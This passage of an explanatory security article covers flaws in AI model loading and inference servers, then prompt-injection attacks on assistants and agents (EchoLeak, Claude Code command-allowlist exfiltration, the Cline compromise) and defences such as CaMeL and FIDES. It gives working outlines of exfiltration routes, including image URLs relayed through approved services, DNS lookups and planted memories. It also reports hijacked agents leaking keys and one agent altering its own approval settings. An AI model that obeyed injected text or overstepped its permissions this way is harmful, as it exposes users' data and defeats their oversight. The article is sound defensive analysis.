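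Owners had practical reasons to hesitate, as some reported that converted files wouldn't load or that models performed worse after conversion. These complaints come from 27 requests that had attracted discussion, so they don't show how often conversion fails. One developer valued the new format mainly because it loads faster, which may persuade more people than a security warning. Conversion also had a security problem, because the tool has to load the pickle file to convert it. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use this to take over the conversion service.

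### A configuration file that fetched a program

A safetensors file needs other files to go with it. The most important is the configuration, a short text file that lists the model's size, type and settings. Hugging Face's Transformers library reads it to build the network, then fills in the parameters. Some models also need their own Python code, which the library doesn't run unless the user changes a default setting. Many companies treat this default as the guarantee that downloading a model is safe.

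Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes CVE-2026-4372, a flaw that let a configuration file bypass the setting. The flaw arose from three pieces of code.

- The library copied every entry in the downloaded configuration into its own settings, including internal ones that outsiders were never supposed to change.
- One internal setting chose the code for one of the model's main calculations. If its value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, the library downloaded a program from there.
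- The part of the library that ran the downloaded program never consulted the setting that refuses remote code.

The developers had seen part of the danger, so their code discarded the public version of the setting when it came from a downloaded file. It did not discard the internal version, which the public one controlled. The attack did not depend on the format of the parameters, so even a model stored entirely in safetensors could carry it.

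Sources disagree about which versions were vulnerable. The official description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), covers every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security says the dangerous code first appeared in version 4.56.0, in August 2025, and worked only if the user had installed an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security's account is more convincing because it identifies the change that introduced the flaw. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw on 4 March 2026.

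The narrower account also suggests that fewer systems were exposed. People downloaded the affected versions about 232 million times in the six months before the fix, but the optional package only about 1.7 million times. Pluto Security argues that this concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, since the package is common on powerful servers that hold valuable passwords. The package's limited use probably both reduced the risk and concentrated it. Pluto Security describes no real attack that used the flaw.

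After the repair, the library ignores two named internal settings in a downloaded configuration. This denylist will fail if somebody later adds a third dangerous setting. The library also asks for the user's consent before it runs such a program, unless the program comes from an official Hugging Face collection. The consent check is much stronger because it happens where the program starts and so covers every route there. Fail-safe defaults would go further by accepting only configuration entries that the library knows, but this would probably break many models whose developers added their own.

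Hugging Face released the fix within ten days of the report but gave it one line in the release notes, and the public CVE entry appeared 81 days later. Almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

### Checks in the wrong place

Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which runs models that generate images, had a similar problem. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traced several flaws to one design decision. The library asked for consent in the step that downloads a model, but ran the model's code in a later step without checking again. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* lists variants of the mistake. In one, the user took a model from one repository and its extra code from another, and the library checked only the model's repository.

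If the model was already on the user's disk, the library skipped the download step, which included the check. Zaban and Shani also found a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the request that fetched the configuration for checking and the request that fetched everything else. A repository that changed in between could pass the check and then deliver different code. The attack would hit only the few users who happened to be loading the model at that moment, but a popular model has many users, so it is more likely that someone would be.

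Complete mediation requires a check at the point of access, and version 0.38.0 moved the check to where the library loads code. The company released that version on 1 May, about six weeks after Zaban and Shani's report (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*). The repair adds little work for users, since those who want the extra code have to say so only once. The gap between two requests needs a further precaution, which is for the user to name the exact version of the repository to load. Someone then has to update that version by hand whenever the model's owner fixes a mistake.

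CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a third flaw, which became public in September. It affects a function for customised text generation. In versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, the function downloaded a model's Python file to disk before asking whether the user trusted it, and the file stayed there even if the user answered no.

This flaw, CVE-2026-80047, is less serious than the others because the library did wait for consent before running the file. However, CERT/CC says that in some set-ups a later, trusted load could use the saved copy. The other functions CERT/CC compared already asked for consent before downloading anything, so the fix is to move the request ahead of the download. When CERT/CC published its note on 1 September, Hugging Face had released no patch and made no statement.

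### Malicious models in November 2026

On 26 November, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) attributes the models to two attackers. All five used GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. GGUF files hold arrays and descriptive data, but not the kind of instructions found in pickle files.

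Both attackers used the chat template, a small program stored with a language model that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. The software that runs the template blocks its access to the operating system, so it couldn't attack the computer directly, but it could still add text to the model's input without the user seeing it. In one attacker's models, a certain phrase from the user made the template insert a false instruction for an AI agent to download and run a program. In the other's, the template added an instruction to begin every answer with a command, in the hope that the user would copy and run it.

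The command unpacked a remote-control program from the end of the model file. GGUF loaders read the arrays listed in the header and ignore anything after them, so the extra data did not affect how the model worked. The safetensors loader rejects any file whose arrays don't fill it exactly. This is a clear case of fail-safe defaults, though it also means rejecting the occasional file with harmless padding. This check would not stop an attack through the chat template, which models in safetensors format also have, in a separate file.

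The second attacker first published the models with ordinary templates and added the harmful ones later. A scan on the day of upload could therefore have found only the hidden program, and antivirus software did not recognise the compressed copy. Complete mediation means scanning a repository again whenever any file in it changes, which takes a lot of computation on a site with more than three million repositories.

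Five models in 3.27 million is a tiny share, but the count includes only malicious GGUF models that this scan could detect. Even a rare malicious upload can spread widely. Pluto Security reported that in May a malicious repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending models and gathered about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, even though victims had to run a script by hand. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face itself through a dataset.

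### One unsafe function, copied between projects

A model that serves many users runs on an inference server, a program that receives requests, passes them to the model and returns the answers. Large models need several processes or machines that exchange messages, and many servers send these messages with a library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version includes a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step.

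The function is safe only if every sender is trustworthy. In 2024, the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack used it on a network connection that required no password, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server by sending it a message. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that the same mistake then turned up in other projects because developers had copied the code. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular inference server, began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, another inference server. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) dates the public report to November 2025.

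| Project | Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format for plain data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine the default; the older one stayed vulnerable |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Checks a secret code on each message, from version 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with another data-only format |
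| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No number listed | None by November 2025 |
| SGLang | No number listed at the time | Incomplete in November 2025 |

The version number for TensorRT-LLM and the warning about vLLM's older engine come from DigiconAsia. A data-only format is the stronger repair. It removes the attack because the message can't contain instructions. Requiring a secret keeps strangers out but leaves pickle in place, so anyone who obtains the secret can still run code. NVIDIA's choice may have been easier to add to a working product, since developers who give up pickle have to convert every kind of object their processes exchange.

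Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, but the company doesn't say how many of the thousands were vulnerable.

A copied mistake has kept turning up in SGLang. In March 2026, CERT/CC described two more parts of it that unpickled network messages without checking the sender. In May, CERT/CC reported three more flaws and noted that the maintainers had not replied (*SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability*, 2026). CVE-2026-14890 followed in July. It is the same pattern in another component and affects versions up to and including 0.5.14, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026). Most of these flaws can be exploited only if an administrator has turned on an optional feature and an attacker can reach the server over the network.

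The project wrote its own restricted loader for pickle, but CERT/CC reports that attackers could bypass it because it relied on an incomplete denylist. CERT/CC also reports that another function could fall back on unrestricted pickle when it loaded a model's parameters. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a file that the safe loader can't read should not be loaded at all. The fallback instead loads these files, which are the least trustworthy, without restrictions.

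### Server flaws that expose the model

In most of the earlier cases, attackers fooled a model to harm the product around it. An attacker who breaks into an inference server instead uses an ordinary software flaw to reach the model.

NVIDIA's inference server, Triton, runs Python models in a separate process and exchanges data with that process through shared memory, which both can read and write. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an outsider with no account could access that memory.

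1. The attacker sends a request that is too large. Triton refuses it, but the error message includes the private name of the shared region.
2. Triton also lets customers name a shared region of their own, so that large inputs don't have to travel over the network. The attacker gives the private name instead.
3. Triton doesn't check who owns the region. It accepts the name, and the attacker can now use ordinary requests to read and change the memory that the server uses to control the Python process.

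From there, Wiz says, an attacker could take over the server, steal the models, read other people's data or change the models' answers. The company withheld the details of the last stage, so outsiders can't fully verify that a complete takeover is possible. The first two flaws are clear. When the server refused a request, it revealed the name, which was the only fact the attacker lacked. Complete mediation would have stopped the attack at step 3 even with the name public, because an ownership check doesn't depend on keeping the name secret.

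Wiz reported the problem on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published the fix on 4 August. Versions before 25.07 are vulnerable, and the same update fixed 14 other flaws, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two more flaws, in versions up to 25.06, that a remote attacker could use to crash the server. The researcher who found them was new to the company and started with automated tools.

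An attacker may be able to steal a model without breaking in. CERT/CC found that when an administrator had set no access keys, the model server SGLang let anyone on the network use two of its functions to copy all of a model's parameters. The thief then has a model that the owner paid to train, and can also practise attacks on it in private.

SGLang's flaw should be fixed with a fail-safe default, so that a server without keys refuses these requests from other machines. Developers often leave such checks off so that newcomers can get a server running with one command. Requiring a key would add a few minutes to each newcomer's setup.

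## AI assistants that act on a stranger's text

An attacker who can't reach any of a company's servers can still email its employees. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, send a company's private data to an outsider. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. Aim called the attack EchoLeak.

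When an employee asks Copilot a question, ordinary code searches the email, files and chats that the employee can read and copies the most relevant passages into the model's prompt. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that only employees can use Copilot, but that its search also brings in material from outside the company.

The attack works only if the search selects the attacker's email. Programs of this kind often turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then choose the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Aim didn't know how Copilot's search worked, so it wrote a long email that covered many common office topics. If such an email has 20 sections, each with an independent 5% chance of matching a given question, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If none matches, the email can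 still be selected for a later question.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Copilot's model receives the developers' rules, the employee's question, the private files and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, t₁ to tₙ. It then calculates

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ),

the probability of each possible next token. Nothing in this expression records who wrote which token. A request in the email can make an answer that carries it out more likely, just as the employee's own request does.

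Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the model processes the markers as tokens, just like the text they surround, and the training only makes it less likely to follow those instructions. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), persistent attackers have consistently got past such markers, and programs that look for instructions hidden in data have also failed against attackers who adapt.

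jmason.ie's *Claude Code* (2025) compares the problem to the old telephone network, which carried its control tones on the same line as the callers' voices. A caller who played the right tone could control the network. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but a language model has only one.

Complete separation would also prevent some behaviour that people want from an agent. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise a problem report. The agent reads that the problem depends on another one and summarises both, so a stranger's text has usefully changed its task. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how much it changes the task. The model can't reliably judge where the text came from, because anybody can write that a message comes from the boss.

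Nor would separation stop every attack. An invoice with a false account number can misdirect a payment without containing a single instruction.

### How the data left the company

EchoLeak began with the decision to put mail from strangers into the same context as private files, where Copilot's model could use all of it in one answer. Ravia argues that this breaks least privilege, because an email from outside the company should not be able to refer to data from inside it. The model acted as a confused deputy, using the employee's access on the attacker's behalf.

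Microsoft had a classifier meant to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim got past it with an email in ordinary English, whereas Trail of Bits had to hide its instructions from the user in a resized picture. Aim's email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so it looked like a normal request from a colleague or supplier. The classifier let through anything it did not recognise as an attack, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Reversing the rule would be impractical, because a filter that stopped every email containing a request would stop most business mail.

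The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information it could find into a web address on the attacker's server. Opening the address would send that information to the server. Microsoft's code removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed some of the ways to write a link in the formatting language. This was a failure of complete mediation, because the display code recognized links that the filter did not. Some scanners and loaders similarly interpret the same pickle file differently.

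So far, the employee still had to click. Aim removed that step by making the model write the address of a picture, which a browser fetches automatically when the answer appears. Under least privilege, a model's answer could not start network connections, since answering a question doesn't require any.

The display code did limit pictures to a list of approved sites, most of them Microsoft's own. But one approved service, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch any outside address on request, so the browser could reach the attacker's server through it. This was another failure of complete mediation, because the code checked only the first destination against the list.

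The email also included an instruction to its recipient not to mention the email, and Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

### Which repair would have been enough

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences with six parts of the attack. They expect four of the eight to stop the leak. One is human approval, and the other three restrict which addresses the software can contact. The comparison is theoretical. One passage refers to "our tests", but they say elsewhere in the paper that they ran no experiments.

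The paper is also inconsistent about whether keeping outside mail away from questions on internal matters would stop EchoLeak. According to the text, the attack would then fail "by design", but according to the table, the data would still get out. The table may cover cases where employees ask Copilot to include outside mail. Otherwise the text is right, because the model can't follow instructions in an email it never receives.

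The judgments in the table below cover each repair on its own. They follow from the published description of the attack, and nobody has tested them on Copilot.

| Repair | Would it have stopped EchoLeak? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep outside mail out of answers about private files | Yes, unless the employee asks for both | Answers miss facts that arrived by email |
| Improve the classifier | Only until the attacker rewords the email | More false alarms |
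| Remove every link to an outside site, however it is written | Perhaps not, since the final version used a Microsoft address | Answers lose useful links |
| Never fetch an address that the model wrote | Yes, though a link could still work if the employee clicked it | Some pictures disappear from answers |
| Stop the Teams service from fetching outside addresses | Yes, but only through that service | Any feature that relies on those fetches stops working |

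The best single repair was probably to stop the display code from fetching addresses that the model wrote. This is a small change to ordinary code, it works however an attacker words the email, and most employees would hardly notice it. Copilot could still show pictures that Microsoft's own code had chosen.

Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that leaves a system open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. An office assistant is of little use if it can't read private files or incoming mail, so designers will usually find it easiest to restrict how it sends data out.

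### Microsoft's fix and a similar flaw a year later

Microsoft began repairs by April 2025 and finished them in May, about four months after Aim's report. The repairs were made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes some kinds of links and pictures from outside text, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of outside mail.

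Nobody seems to have been harmed. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft as saying that attackers had not reached sensitive data. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but the stolen data would have passed through Teams, so it may well have had records to check. Windows Central blames the default configuration in its headline, but Ravia knew of no setting an administrator could have changed to prevent the attack.

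Ravia also calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on an application built on a language model. Willison more accurately calls it an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products. Its important advance was that the victim didn't have to click anything.

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another way to steal data through Copilot, called SearchLeak. The Next Web reports that it combined three flaws and could take emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* explains that the display code's list of approved sites failed again, this time because the attacker could make Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetch an address for them. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* says the company has fully fixed the flaw and that users don't need to do anything.

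SearchLeak shows why fixing one approved service at a time is a weak defense. A list of trusted sites is only as safe as the least secure service on it, and large companies run many services whose developers never expected an AI assistant's display code to depend on them.

### A command that looked harmless

A list of approved commands caused a similar problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Claude Code can read a project's files without asking, but it normally asks the developer before it runs a command. To avoid constant interruptions, Anthropic let it run the commands on this allow-list without approval.

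Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how an attacker could steal passwords and access keys through a few network-testing commands that the assistant could run without asking the user. To find another computer, these commands look up its name, and the lookup can reach a server that the attacker controls. If the name contains a secret, the attacker receives it. The commands look harmless because they don't upload files.

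An attacker could put the instructions in a source code file, a web page or anything else the agent might read. The agent would then collect a secret from the developer's machine and send it out without asking for permission. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". The list classified commands by name, but the risk depended on what each command did with its arguments. The exception in Cortex XDR had the same fault, since it exempted any program launched with the right words in its command line.

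Rehberger found the list in the program's own files and asked Claude Code to look for entries that an attacker could misuse, and it identified the network commands. The model itself gave some protection by refusing Rehberger's first, direct requests for the secrets. It also refused to contact addresses that belong to well-known security testing services, but this check too relied on names, so the model accepted an ordinary address that Rehberger controlled.

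Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and proposed taking the network commands off the list. Anthropic reported it fixed on 6 June. Neither Rehberger nor OSV reports a theft by anyone else. With the commands off the list, developers have to approve an occasional harmless connection test. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest letting such commands contact only trusted or approved addresses. This would interrupt developers less often, but someone would have to maintain a second list, of addresses.

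A second list in Claude Code had a similar fault. The agent's tool for reading web pages could visit any page on Hugging Face without needing permission, including pages that an attacker had put there. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Hugging Face counted the agent's requests for model files as downloads. An attacker could therefore steal information by making the agent request certain files and watching the public download counts. Each request reveals very little, so stealing anything long this way is slow.

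OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 as affected. Anthropic fixed the first list, which covered network commands, in version 1.0.4, so the Hugging Face entry was already in the product by then, and it stayed there for about another year. Checking the effect of every approved command and site takes much longer than deleting the entries somebody has reported.

### Eleven attacks, sorted by principle

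Christodorescu, Rehberger and colleagues classified 11 attacks on agents by the security principles each one violated. The list includes the attack involving network commands in Claude Code but not EchoLeak. Its Copilot case is a 2024 attack that required the user to click a link.

They found that secure information flow was the principle violated most often. It restricts where data may go based on the data's source and sensitivity. Designs such as CaMeL try to enforce it in the code around the model.

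| Principle | Attacks | One of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a browser, copied a user's personal details from one site to an attacker's page |
| Least privilege | 6 | Devin, a programming agent, used a testing tool to put all its files on the public internet |
| Complete mediation | 3 | DeepSeek's website ran a program hidden in an uploaded text file, which let the attacker take over the user's account |
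| Protecting the trusted computing base from tampering | 2 | Amp, another programming agent, changed its own settings to approve the attacker's commands |
| Allowing for human mistakes | 2 | A web page got an agent to paste a harmful command into its computer, a trick first used on people |

These counts are weak evidence of how common each fault is, because Rehberger discovered ten of the 11 attacks and the researchers chose cases that would illustrate the principles. Nine of the 11 ended with an attacker obtaining data or access to it, as one would expect from a researcher who often looks for ways to steal data.

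The score of 11 out of 11 is also partly due to how the researchers defined a violation of information flow. They counted one when Devin exposed its files because the agent had accepted instructions from an unknown source. By that standard, every successful prompt injection is a violation. The figure for least privilege is more informative because a prompt injection can succeed even against an agent that has only the permissions it needs.

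Even that figure depends on judgment. In one attack, a malicious document or website planted false memories in the ChatGPT app for Mac computers. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker, hidden in the address of an invisible picture. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a later paper that analyses the same 11 attacks, says in its text that this attack violated least privilege because the app could contact any server at any time. Its table doesn't list that violation, and the earlier paper doesn't mention it in either its text or its table.

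The later paper's text and table also differ on Cursor, an AI code editor that leaked secrets after reading a malicious work ticket. The text lists four violated principles, and the table lists only two. If the text is right about both Cursor and ChatGPT, the totals rise from six to seven for least privilege, from three to four for complete mediation, and from two to three for tampering. The text is more persuasive about ChatGPT, since an app that stores memories doesn't need to load pictures from arbitrary servers.

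Some of these faults would be easy to fix. Amp could deny the agent access to its settings file, so that developers would have to edit the file by hand to approve a new command. The Cursor attack is harder to prevent through design, because it worked only when the developer had turned off some or all approval requests.

### Demonstrations in 2026

Researchers kept finding such attacks in 2026, many of them in software build pipelines, which automatically test and publish new versions of a program. Agents in these pipelines often read text from strangers because anyone can report a problem or propose a change to a public project.

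In April, a researcher put an instruction in the title of a proposed code change. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's security review agent then published its own access key as a comment. The same attack worked on agents from Google and GitHub. Blocking connections to unknown servers would not have stopped the leak, because the secret left through the comments, which the agent was supposed to write. To prevent it, the surrounding code would have had to check each comment for secrets or keep the key where the agent couldn't read it.

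*Security Flaw in Claude Code Illustrates the Risk of AI* describes a related flaw, since patched, that Microsoft researchers found in Claude Code's tool for GitHub. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows Rovo, an assistant for workplace software, leaking project tickets and documents without the user clicking anything, even though Rovo has a setting that lets a company restrict web searches. In July, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) attributes all four attacks to the same flaw.

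Most of this evidence comes from researchers who were trying to make the agents fail, and some of them work for companies that sell protection. PointGuard AI is one such company, but its *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* says that the cases it covers were demonstrations, not confirmed attacks. However, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents.

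### From a problem report to an unwanted program

An attack on Cline, an AI tool for programmers, affected real users. Cline used Claude Code as an agent to sort the problem reports people filed on its public GitHub page. Whenever anyone filed a report, an automated job started the agent with the report's title in its prompt. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the agent could run commands and change files. A stranger could therefore write a title that made it install and run a program.

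Willison (2026) points out that the sorting job had no access to the secrets Cline used to publish new versions. Its designers had applied least privilege there, but an attacker still obtained a publishing token. According to a report listed by the AI Incident Database, the suspected method was cache poisoning, which means planting files in storage that several automated jobs share. If so, separating the secrets failed because the jobs still shared that storage, contrary to the principle of least common mechanism.

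Cline had time to prevent this. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says the security researcher Adnan Khan told Cline about the flaw on 1 January 2026. Khan had tested the attack on a copy of the project, and somebody else found the public test before Khan published an account of it. Cline removed the sorting job but did not cancel the job's publishing credential, according to isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*.

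On 17 February, the attacker used the stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says it was available for about eight hours. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. Cline says that the release delivered no malicious code and that its extensions for code editors were unaffected.

The title of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) overstates what is known, because the post behind it reports about 4,000 downloads, and one computer can download a program several times. But the people affected had an agent they had never asked for, OpenClaw, with full access to their computers. The attacker could have chosen something much worse.

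Cancelling the credential in January would have prevented the release, but would have required creating a new one and updating whatever used it. Giving the sorting agent permission only to read reports and add labels would have stopped the attack earlier, since a misleading title could then have caused nothing worse than a wrong label. But the agent would have been less useful, because it couldn't have run the program to check whether a reported problem was real.

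## Designing an agent as if its model were already compromised

Cline's sorting agent could run commands, so anyone who could steer its model could run commands too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should assume from the start that somebody can steer the model. An operating system lets an unknown program request anything, but trusted code outside the program decides what it gets. The paper recommends treating models the same way. Instructions injected through an email, a model error and harmful behavior learned in training can all lead to the same harmful request, and the same check should stop it regardless of the cause.

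David C made much the same argument for the NCSC in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Many engineers who know web security assume that prompt injection resembles SQL injection. David C calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a complete fix exists, when developers may never have a fix for prompt injection as complete as prepared statements are for SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had connected databases to many websites without protecting them, and developers adopted better habits after a decade of break-ins. David C warns that companies now adding language models to most of their software could repeat this pattern.

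The NCSC advises designers to work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, then limit that with ordinary code. David C likes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could, which would have stopped EchoLeak. The rule would also stop the assistant from looking up the stranger's order in the company's files. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich designed in 2025, avoids some of this loss of function by restricting individual pieces of data instead of the whole agent.

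### How CaMeL divides the work

CaMeL uses two language models, with ordinary code between them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it handles a request.

1. The planner, a language model, reads the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a small program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes every tool call. It tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
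3. When the program needs to find something in a text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, called the quarantined model. This model has no tools. It returns a value of a fixed type, such as an email address, and the planner never sees the value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their tags and then allows or refuses the call.

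Willison proposed the division between two models in 2023. CaMeL added the tags and policies because an attacker who can't change the plan may still change the data that passes through it.

### An address in the meeting notes

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the budget report and says that Bob's address is in Monday's meeting notes. The planner might write this program, simplified here:

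```
notes   = read_file("Monday's notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's email address", notes)
report  = read_file("Budget report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes adds a line telling the assistant to delete the user's calendar and send every file to an outside address. The line can't change the program, because the planner finished writing it before the interpreter opened the notes. The program has no step that deletes anything, and it attaches only one file.

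The attacker can still change the value of *address*. The quarantined model reads the notes and may well return the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL depends on the policy to catch this. If *R(d)* is the set of people who may read document *d*, a sensible policy for email is

allow send(d, a) only if a ∈ R(d).

The attacker is not on the report's list of readers, so the interpreter blocks the email. However, if everyone in the finance department may read the report, the attacker could still divert it to the wrong person in finance. They could also prevent the email by getting the quarantined model to return no address. A legitimate request also fails if nobody has added Bob to the list, unless the system lets the user approve an exception.

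The program is much like a prepared statement, with a fixed command and placeholders for the data. The quarantined model is as easy to fool as any other, so CaMeL is consistent with the NCSC's warning. CaMeL limits what an attacker gains by fooling it.

CaMeL trusts its planner to write a program that isn't malicious, because the planner receives no untrusted data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no such assumption about any model. If a planner had picked up a harmful goal in training, only the policies could block the resulting actions.

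A planner can also give away control of the agent by accident. One banking task in a standard test requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran this task with CaMeL's policy checks switched off. In some runs, the planner wrote a loop that called whichever tool the file specified, so whoever wrote the file controlled the agent.

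### What CaMeL costs

The standard test is AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the chat program Slack. It also injects instructions into the data that the agent reads. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks "with provable security", while an undefended system solves 84%. On those figures, the defence reduces the number of tasks solved by about a twelfth.

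The result depends heavily on the planner. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's results by setting for two models. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL solved between 62.5% and 81.4% of the tasks in each setting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it solved about half the tasks in three settings but only 1.4% in travel. The same model solved 64% of the travel tasks under a different defence, so it could do most of them. One general difficulty is that CaMeL's planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output first.

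Outside tests found a larger loss of usefulness. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two newer models. Without policy checks, it solved 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With the checks on, both figures fell to 37.5%. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code to run on all 97 tasks and reports that CaMeL solved 29, while SecureClaw's own defence solved 59. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL in that test succeeded.

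These results don't disprove the 77% figure. The 37.5% comes from so few banking tasks that its margin of error is 26.6 percentage points either way, and the SecureClaw test compared the researchers' own system with an adapted version of a rival's code. But both results suggest that a company shouldn't expect to lose only seven percentage points. The loss depends on how strict the policies are and how often the work requires acting on text from strangers.

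Garby and colleagues also separated the effect of the plan from that of the policies. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that an honest program for the task would never use. Writing the program first generally stops these attacks without any policy. In the other 47, the honest program already contained the steps the attacker needed. With the policy checks on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished.

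CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. The increase is larger for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. On 17 such tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) counted 456,105 output tokens with CaMeL and 13,120 without it, about 35 times as many. The planner has to write instructions in advance for every screen the agent might see. Some of the difference may come from retries, because the agents with CaMeL had up to five attempts at each task.

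### Two leaks in the tracking

The CaMeL paper left a formal proof of the system's security to future work, and Garby and colleagues found two ways for a secret to get past the tags. One occurs when the program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a public variable called *rich* to true, then changes it to false if a customer's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the second step never runs, so the interpreter never marks *rich* as depending on the balance. The variable keeps its public tag even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Specialists in information flow have known about this problem for decades.

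The other leak comes from refusals. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL tries again, using an ordinary Python loop outside the tracking. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it. Blacklight's refusals also helped attackers in this way. To use either leak, an attacker would need the planner to write a suitable program, which text in an email or file can't make it do.

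### FIDES keeps the ordinary loop

Microsoft's FIDES, like an ordinary agent, lets the model see the results of each step before it chooses the next. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two labels on each piece of data, one recording whether it is trusted and the other recording who may read it. Two main policies use these labels. The agent may take an important action only if untrusted data had no part in choosing it, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it.

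If the model read an untrusted email directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the email. It can also have an isolated model summarise the email into another variable.

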